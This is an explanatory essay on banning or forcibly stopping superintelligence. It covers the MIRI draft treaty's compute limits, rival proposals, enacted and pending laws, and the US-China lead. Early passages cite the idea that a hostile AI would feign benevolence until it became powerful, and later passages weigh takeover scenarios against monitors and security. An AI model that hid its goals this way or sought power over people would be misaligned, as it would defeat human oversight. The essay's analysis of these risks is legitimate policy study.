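# Law and Force Against Hostile Superintelligence, and Why Both Are Hard to Enforce

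## What law and force are meant to do, and whom they fail to reach

A superintelligence, often called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though some AI companies openly plan to. Most work on the danger is technical research into how to give such a system goals that people could accept. Some people doubt that this research will succeed in time, or at all, and have proposed two other protections. One is a law forbidding anyone to build a superintelligence. The other is force, against those who try anyway or against the machine itself.

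A hostile superintelligence is one whose goals conflict with human survival or freedom, whether or not it hates anyone. Older texts call such a system "unfriendly". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) attribute the danger to indifference. People need energy and other scarce resources to live, and a machine with different uses for those resources might take them. They add that such a machine might act benevolently until it became powerful, because people who saw its real goals would destroy it.

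Jurisdiction is the territory, people and things over which a state may make and enforce law. A French court can fine a company in Lyon and seize its computers, but it cannot do either to a ministry in Pyongyang.

The pessimism about technical safety starts from the way companies make AI. Engineers build a modern system by running a fairly simple procedure that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and found that claim unproven.

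Even people who expect engineers to work out how to build safe AI have reason to look beyond engineering. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that nearly all advanced systems have to be safe, or something has to stop the others from doing great harm. If a careful laboratory learns to make its own systems safe, a careless one may still build dangerous ones.

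### Where law and force sit among the proposed responses

Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. They sorted the proposals into societal action, external constraints on a system's behaviour, and internal design that makes a system safe in itself. Law falls under societal action, both as regulation of research and as "relinquishment", or giving up the technology. Force against a machine is closest to the external constraints, most of which involve confining an AI to a sealed environment. They have no heading for military force against people who break a ban. They discuss war mainly as a risk, for instance that a nation losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike.

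They cautiously supported regulation, because they thought an arms race over AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes and because states have brought many other technologies under international rules. They also listed many difficulties, including that nobody can say exactly where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins, that industry would lobby, and that developers who privately thought the fears overblown might follow only the letter of the rules.

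Sotala and Yampolskiy were much harsher about outlawing AGI, which they did not consider viable. Supporters of a ban had pointed out that China abandoned seafaring in the 1400s and Japan abandoned firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that neither change lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries did give up the pesticide DDT and CFC refrigerants, but those had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none. They knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had given up for good. They put their long-term hopes in internal design, above all in systems that learn human values.

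### The dispute of 2003

The people most worried about AI had reached a similar verdict years earlier. MIRI, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had helped found, was then called the Singularity Institute and aimed to build "Friendly AI", a system that would itself want to benefit people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky argued that Congress would enact whatever sounded plausible to a committee, which would mean unbreakable restraints like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought such restraints missed the point, because once an AI stops wanting to be friendly, its makers have already lost. He also thought a court could not apply a better-informed rule. He compared such a rule to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, since someone who doesn't understand modularity will write code that only looks modular. He expected any regulations to be "completely unworkable"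 and preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the most capable researchers.

He thought a ban was even less likely to succeed. He expected computing power to keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach first of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, and finally of a lone hacker. Meanwhile, the ban would drive AI projects out of public view and give the advantage to whoever defied it.

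In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. He argued that the corporations and governments that owned the largest machines would design them to value profit or power, whatever the researchers wanted. He expected the dangerous AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on researchers' desktops, and thought that only a strong public movement driving government regulation could coerce owners of that size.

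In a mailing list reply the next day, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was someone with enough computing power doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen values could as easily give it fair ones, while anyone who went ahead without that knowledge was committing suicide. He did not believe that a government inspector could tell from a design whether it was safe, or that anybody could enforce Friendliness on a developer who opposed it.

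He then challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation that would improve the odds, in enough detail to enforce it. Hibbard answered on 29 May 2003 that any machine that learns and can perform more than about 10^15 mathematical operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate, police would cultivate informers, and an international body would carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Hibbard also listed "wild cards" that could upset the scheme: a cheap new kind of computer, a human-level AI that needs far less computing power than expected, and Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles to build an unsafe AI in a remote province of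 Kazakhstan.

In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, and gave that as a reason to work on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky has since reversed himself, and *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) calls for an international ban on further escalation of AI capabilities, with specialised chips gathered into a limited number of supervised data centres. MIRI has published a draft treaty along those lines.

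In 2001 he objected to laws that prescribe a safe design. Inspectors would have a much easier job under a law that bans building superintelligence at all and is enforced through chips. But a defiant nation or a lone hacker still threatens the ban proposed in 2026, just as they threatened the one he dismissed in 2001. He now answers with the precedent of nuclear weapons, whose spread states greatly slowed without setting up a world dictatorship. In 2001 he had used nuclear weapons to argue against a ban on AI, inviting its supporters to abolish those weapons first as a test case.

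### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky openly treats a law as a threat. He begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that the state fines people who do not pay their taxes, jails those who do not pay the fine, and shoots those who try to escape from jail. A ban on superintelligence rests on the same sequence. Between states, the last step is military, and Yudkowsky wants governments to be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that violates the ban.

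In Yudkowsky's account, lawful force differs from banditry because people can foresee and avoid it. It comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn, and it is used only against those who break them. He wants it to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, should have to fear only his country, state, county and city, as he did before.

Yudkowsky was writing after someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He condemns such attacks, and mostly argues that they could not work even for someone with no morals. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down tomorrow, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its unneeded chips. If a researcher were stopped from making a key discovery, somebody else would make it a few months later. A movement that uses violence also loses the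 sympathy of the public and of the politicians who can pass the law.

Yudkowsky's argument from replacement is strong. He also cites statistics on the success of nonviolent movements, but that evidence is only fair. One commenter on the post, who had reviewed the research on protest, was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest doesn't, but found the studies too coarse to show what happens when a movement contains both.

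The distinction faces a harder problem abroad. Yudkowsky is describing what he calls a high-functioning state, and he says that not every country is one. A commenter from Russia described laws drafted so that everybody breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. A worldwide ban would have to hold in such countries too, where its enforcement would be neither predictable nor avoidable, though it might still be effective. The same commenter said that after the Russian government failed to block private network connections by technical means, it ordered IT companies to block the customers who used them, and the companies began to comply.

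### Does anything short of a universal ban help?

Yudkowsky insists that the ban hold everywhere because he thinks a partial ban would only slightly delay everyone's death. Closing one coal-fired power station keeps its carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere even if others stay open, but shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of people. It would also delay the outcome by less than 5%, because many researchers work in parallel and losing a few does not slow the whole field in proportion.

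This argument holds only if superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone and stays that way however long people wait. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 50% and falls by one percentage point with each month of preparation. A measure that delays superintelligence by three months then saves, in expectation, 3% of 8.3 billion people, or about 250 million lives. Commenters who defended local efforts reasoned similarly that if Google's laboratory were in the lead, closing it might give the world months to pass laws or make AI safer.

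*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates how much an extra month of research would reduce risk for a single laboratory. The probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard that builds up over the course of development. The extra month makes later development safer but adds some hazard while the lab learns. With the paper's starting values, the first effect lowers H by 0.119 and the second raises it by 0.002, for a net reduction of about 0.117. If H were 1, the month would cut the probability of catastrophe from 63% to about 59%. If the lab learned nothing in the meantime, delay would only add hazard. The estimate assumes that the lab resumes exactly the path it left, which is doubtful while computing power keeps growing, and a rival that kept working could cancel the benefit.

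Delay also has a downside. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that with the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies, which holds for any x below 97%. This is the break-even point for life expectancy, not the level of risk worth taking, and it depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

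When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Yet Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree at least as much about the inputs as about the logic. Never launching superintelligence is also the best choice in Bostrom's model if the starting risk is extremely high and progress on safety is negligible.

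Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist's own chance of being killed by AI was 99.5%. Most researchers seem to hold far less extreme views. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of this magnitude. At 10% the all-or-nothing argument fails, but the case for having some law still holds, since no government would knowingly license a factory with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

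The nuclear precedent also counts against the argument. States slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it, and Yudkowsky himself mentions North Korea having around 50 bombs. A ban on superintelligence that was violated to that extent would be a failure by his standard, though someone who thinks the risk is moderate and falling would consider it a major success.

### Doubts about the premise

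Other critics reject the picture of a hostile and unstoppable machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the computer scientist Blay Whitby, who holds that AGIs would have no particular motive to act against people, and that the most intelligent humans have never consistently acquired the most authority. They also discuss the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that human minds are already universal reasoners, so a machine could at best speed up the testing of theories. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that a machine would not need a motive against humanity to act against people, because extra resources help with almost any goal. They add that a machine that thinks faster than people and can copy itself might gain enough power without a higher kind of intelligence.

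That reply shows that a takeover would be useful to many possible machines, but not that the machines people actually train will attempt one or succeed. Kraus questions both points. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured reproduction and produced creatures that crave ice cream, but engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes, which nobody could do with evolution. Weaker AIs may also be able to help make stronger ones safe. Nor is intelligence the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories would hinder a hostile system, as would cheap AI monitors reading its output, and by then billions of other capable AI agents might exist to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody could count on those agents to side with humans.

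Kraus does not dismiss the danger, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. But his doubts change what law and force would have to achieve. If making a superintelligence safe is only moderately hard, a temporary or imperfect restriction might give researchers enough time to do it. If people could defeat a hostile superintelligence, force would still be useful after someone had built one.

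### Three actors out of reach

Whatever its terms, a prohibition has to reach everyone able to build a superintelligence, and some of them lie outside it.

A non-party state is one that has not joined a treaty or has left it. The treaty does not bind it, and its territory lies outside other governments' jurisdiction, so they can use only persuasion, pressure or attack. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that a single nation's refusal might lead to catastrophe. Restraint elsewhere could even encourage a nation to refuse, because being first would bring economic and military advantages. States may also race out of fear. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states may race even though both expect catastrophe, because each fears a rival's head start more.

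A government can't enforce a law against a project it hasn't found, even one inside its jurisdiction. Several writers in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey thought AGI would be far easier to conceal than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure, because frontier research tends to need investment large enough for others to notice. So far that has been true of the largest systems, which companies train on enormously expensive collections of chips. It would stop being true if somebody reached human-level AI with a small fraction of the expected computing power, which is one of Hibbard's wild cards.

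Law may also fail to reach the superintelligence itself. It works on people because they can foresee a punishment and want to avoid it, and because somebody stronger is ready to carry it out. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that threats of punishment might fail against an AGI that had become vastly more powerful than humans. They also report a near-consensus that external constraints could gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. If that is right, a ban can work only by restraining people before such a system exists.

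## Writing the prohibition

A ban that has to work before a superintelligence exists must forbid something that people do earlier. The most obvious wording forbids anyone from building a superintelligence. The law can instead forbid a precursor, something measurable that developers need first, such as a very large training run or a large cluster of AI chips. It can also forbid the research that would make superintelligence possible. The fullest draft so far combines all three, because each has a fault that the others partly cover.

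### Outcomes and precursors

Campaigners often ask governments to forbid any AI that could lead to human extinction. Katalina, a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025) that no court could apply such a rule in time. If the law defines the forbidden AI by the extinction it causes, nobody has broken it until everyone is dead. Laws in other fields target risky conditions instead. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in, and American export law punishes anyone who supplies restricted software without a licence, whatever they intended.

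Strictly, this objection defeats only a law that applies only after the deaths. A drafter can forbid any machine that could destroy humanity, and a court could in principle apply that wording while everyone was still alive. But the court would need proof that a machine was that dangerous, and testing it once it is finished may be too late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), whose *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains MIRI's draft treaty, would have preferred to limit AI systems by what the systems can do. They gave up the idea because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

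A law against trying to build a superintelligence would not cover building one by accident. A company that only wants a better programming assistant could make a superintelligence without trying to. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite, also depends on intent, since it bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) asks whether a fuzzy definition would really be a dealbreaker for a ban, given how often the law relies on fuzzy terms. Katalina answers that a court that confuses murder with manslaughter does limited harm, whereas a single mistake about superintelligence could be final. Vague rules are also easy to get round when the only penalty is a fine. Multinational companies arrange their taxes to obey the law while defeating most of its purpose, and Katalina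 thinks a ban that companies could avoid to the same degree would be useless.

Katalina takes nuclear arms control as a model, which relies on figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. But an exact rule can still cover the wrong things. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 listed named models, certain features and magazines of more than ten rounds, but left powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles on sale. Limits on computing power have the same weakness, because they restrict large but harmless medical models and miss any new method of building a dangerous machine with less computing. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, calls computing power a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

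Katalina also thinks computing limits are too blunt and would rather forbid particular abilities, such as self-replication without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale, and systematic deception. These are closer to the danger than a count of operations is. But inspectors can find them only in a model that has already been trained, whereas a developer can estimate the computing for a training run before it starts. This is a strong reason to begin with computing power in a law meant to keep the machine from existing.

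### How the MIRI draft agreement works

Scher and colleagues combine outcome and precursor wording. Article II defines artificial superintelligence by outcome, as any AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. The same article requires states to presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. The definition gives the reason for the ban, but inspectors only have to check whether someone exceeded the limits without authorisation.

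The draft has fifteen articles. Article I contains the general prohibition. Article III creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which runs the system and can propose new limits. The Technical Body's head can change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Article IV limits training. Articles V to VII put AI chips and their manufacture and use under supervision, and Articles VIII and IX restrict research. The remaining articles cover inspections, disputes, the use of force, testing of new models, revision and withdrawal.

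The training limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs while it trains a model:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |

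Before a run in the middle band, the developer must open all its training code and data to the Technical Body and estimate how much computing the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

Post-training is further training of an existing model. Its limit is lower because of the models that companies finished before the treaty. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so no government can stop people from using them, but governments might still stop anyone from greatly improving them.

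An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Two servers with eight H100s each could stay in an ordinary office, but adding a third in the same building would make them a "covered chip cluster," which the owner must declare. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

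These rules cover much harmless work. Every supercomputer counts as a covered cluster, and so may military or intelligence data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it should not apply to spellcheckers. They address this with exceptions. The Technical Body can let developers of self-driving cars or medical technology exceed even the 10^24 limit under supervision, and it can agree to less intrusive checks for sensitive sites.

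### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on unsupervised chips makes sense only alongside the limits on training. In a well-run training job, one H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so sixteen of them do 1.6 × 10^16. The time they need is the size of the training run divided by that speed:

- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week.
- 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

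On the largest unsupervised cluster, it would therefore take a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues set the cluster limit at 16 H100s partly for this reason. They accept that some people will train for a week without permission, because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own that many H100s. The figure of 10^15 assumes low-precision arithmetic and chips working at half their peak speed. At the higher precision that was once standard, reaching either level would take about twice as long.

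The post-training limit fits the cluster limit less well. Sixteen H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. A small group with half a million dollars' worth of chips could download a powerful model and exceed the limit within three months, without owning a cluster it had to declare. This gap matters because post-training starts from a model that is already capable.

Groups could also combine their clusters. A hundred groups with sixteen chips each would together reach 10^24 FLOP in a week if they could split the work efficiently. The draft therefore treats chips networked for a shared task as one cluster, and restricts research into training across multiple sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so a limit on training there would have little effect unless inspectors were present before the run began.

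Developers had already passed the prohibited level when MIRI published the draft. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. MIRI estimated that about 30 exceeded 10^25, the earliest being GPT-4. Developers have since trained more models above both thresholds.

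People could keep using all these models under the treaty, but nobody could train another like them. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they had already built. Scher and colleagues set the training limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms get more out of the same computing power every year.

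The draft restricts training much more than the use of finished models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could automate much of AI development, a treaty would also have to control use, with more invasive measures. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so the draft's assumption is out of date and a treaty signed today would probably need those controls from the start.

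### Why the draft also restricts research

Models improve through better algorithms as well as more computing power. If a law limited only computing power, developers could still improve their models by finding better algorithms.

Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training outside monitored sites, and into better AI chips and ways of making them. The Technical Body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may carry out. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

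Scher and colleagues defend these rules by describing what would happen without them. The computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. Governments might be unable to monitor them, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps that give little warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. A different approach to AI might also need far less computing than expected, which would make it Hibbard's wild card.

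The prohibition would burden people who have done nothing dangerous. The technical staff of the top AI companies number around 5,000, and many of them would have to find other work. The treaty would also hold back chips that use less electricity, because efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide. In the United States, the rules might conflict with freedom of speech. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

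Scher and colleagues do not like the restriction either. They call limits on research "normally a bad idea" and present theirs as something a halt requires. They expect the rules to have negligible effects outside AI, and they expressly permit research on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. They also point out that scientists have accepted limits before. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

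They make a good case that a halt lasting decades would need some restriction on research, but a weaker case that the restriction can stay narrow. Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI", a vague test based on outcomes, which the computing limits had avoided. A method that trains a better model of proteins may also train a better general-purpose model, and its inventor may not know which before trying it. Officials would have to settle such cases one at a time, as American officials already do with nuclear secrets. The other precedents are mixed. The United States used arms export rules to restrict private work on cryptography, but only until 1996.

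### Other places to draw the line

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is older than the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same figure, with regulation starting at 10^21. The 2023 treaty has no general ban on research, but it is much stricter in forbidding people to possess or use a system above the limit, as well as to develop one. GPT-4, which was already on sale, was more than ten times over the limit. The treaty also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence outright, and defines both by how well they perform compared with people. It has no presumption like the one in the MIRI draft, so anyone who stayed under the computing limit could dispute whether a system had reached human level. Miotti expected the limits to need lowering as algorithms improved, and provided for a yearly review in Geneva.

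Aguirre would set the cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, which no model had reached when he wrote. His cap covers all the computing that goes into a model's output. He adds a speed limit of 10^20 operations a second for a model in use, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. A limit on training alone would miss the capability that a finished model gains from having more computing power when it runs. Aguirre wants much of the enforcement to happen inside the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working when its licence runs out.

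Below those caps, Aguirre relies mostly on liability and licensing. Developers would face the harshest rules for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. If such a system did harm, they would have to pay even if nobody proved they had been careless, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so its makers would face lighter rules. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it safe.

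The two limits differ so much because they are meant to stop different things. Aguirre wants an absolute barrier against a runaway to superintelligence, and expects regulators to manage whatever falls short of it. He accepts that a computing cap is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before any system can automate AI research. Aguirre's cap would be much easier to introduce because it would have taken nothing away from anyone in 2025, but for the same reason it would not have slowed anyone down.

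### What enacted laws forbid

The best-known law that bans any kind of AI is the European Union's AI Act, which passed in 2024. Its list of prohibited practices includes:

- manipulating people in ways that cause them harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- inferring emotions at work or in school
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately

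The act's list of banned systems does not include superintelligence. Katalina points out that the bans apply only to selling, deploying or using the listed systems, so a company may still build one internally, and that the usual penalty is a fine. Aguirre similarly objects that the act does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk and leaves companies free to develop them. The act also exempts military AI.

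In 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York passed the RAISE Act, both of which cover the most powerful models. The laws require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and they allow fines for failing to do so, but neither makes it illegal to build a superintelligence.

No U.S. federal law does either. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets developers share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary.

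An outright ban is before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and both versions went to committee. The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

Like the MIRI draft, the bill covers both outcomes and precursors. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Officials could enforce the computing limit while they wrote the rest of the rules, and the department would adjust the limit every year. Casar said the bill also targets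 AI that builds better AI without human input, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The permanent ban has no such number, and its wording has already changed. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would ban human-level AI, and prosecutors could argue that it covers some systems already in use. The later definition instead covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields. Both versions also include any AI that could disempower humanity, so a court would face the same problem of proof as under any other outcome ban.

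The penalties are far heavier than those in the European act. A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which largely answers Katalina's worry that companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business. Outside American jurisdiction, the bill relies on a policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls.

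## Dealing with states that stay outside the treaty

A country that bans superintelligence by itself can affect development well beyond its borders, mostly by controlling its exports, but it cannot compel another state to stop. A treaty also cannot compel states that decline to sign, so its supporters rely on inducements, restricted access to chips and sanctions before anyone considers an attack.

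### How far a national law reaches

A state can pass laws about conduct anywhere in the world, but its police can make arrests only at home or where another government lets them. States often regulate what their own people do abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. The same year an American court sentenced a programmer to more than five years in prison over a conference talk in Pyongyang about cryptocurrency and sanctions. Federal agents had arrested him in Los Angeles, which they could not have done if he had stayed in North Korea.

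Export law goes further because it follows goods as well as people. American rules cover the first sale of a chip to a foreign buyer and many later resales. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, so the United States can bar a Taiwanese manufacturer from supplying a Chinese customer. The manufacturer obeys largely because it needs American tools.

Six months before he introduced the ban on superintelligence, Senator Sanders tried to use export law in this way. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed a set of safeguards. Section 4 would forbid the export of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. It would even cover a sale between two companies in the same foreign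 country. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the export clause would stop a global race, including a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

The list of safeguards is an odd one for that purpose. It would require officials to approve AI products before release, workers to share in the gains, and new data centres to create union jobs without raising electricity bills. Hardly any country has laws on all of this, so the clause would at first cut off both allies and rivals. Yet a country could pass all of those laws and then build a superintelligence that its own officials had wrongly approved as safe. The clause also wouldn't stop foreigners from using chips they already own.

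The Senate sent the bill, S. 4214, to its commerce committee on 25 March 2026, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no later action there. A House version followed in June. PBS reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China.

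The later bill against superintelligence is still in committee too. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, as Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it if it passed. Voters also approved about 33 local measures restricting data centres in November. Landes attributes them mainly to worries about utility bills, noise and strained infrastructure, so they are poor evidence of support for a ban.

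### What a pause by one country would buy

Fetterman's objection depends on how far behind China is. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, concede much of the objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Later measurements support that figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI later found GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, similar to an OpenAI model from the previous December. The gap is narrower on hacking tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British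 government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the best Chinese open models four or five months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects the overall gap to widen to as much as nine months as the United States tightens export controls and acts against the copying of American models.

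*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation from October 2026 that the best Chinese model scored only 3% below the best American one, compared with 15% earlier in the year. The comparison rests on a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A two-point difference near the top of a test can easily represent several months of work, so this result conflicts less with the other estimates than it seems to.

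The six months are the time China would need to reach the present American level. What happens afterwards depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind without these advantages. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would probably progress quickly at first, because they could still learn from today's American models. After that, they would have to make advances on their own, with fewer chips.

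ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead. The argument, however, covers a slowdown, such as a limit on the computing power American companies may use, and a rule that companies hold new models back for safety tests. Such a rule would deprive Chinese developers of new models to copy, but it would not slow the work inside American laboratories, where a superintelligence might first appear.

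In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he limits it to the democracies' lead over China, because slowing by more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear matters more than the measured gap. For example, Americans point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice theirs, although Chinese AI is held back by a shortage of advanced chips and memory.

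Qian is persuasive about modest regulation, but MIRI wants a ban that could last for decades, longer than any measured lead would last. Bringing in China would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China observed a ban, the next closest developer would undermine it, probably within a couple of years.

### Why a treaty cannot bind an outsider

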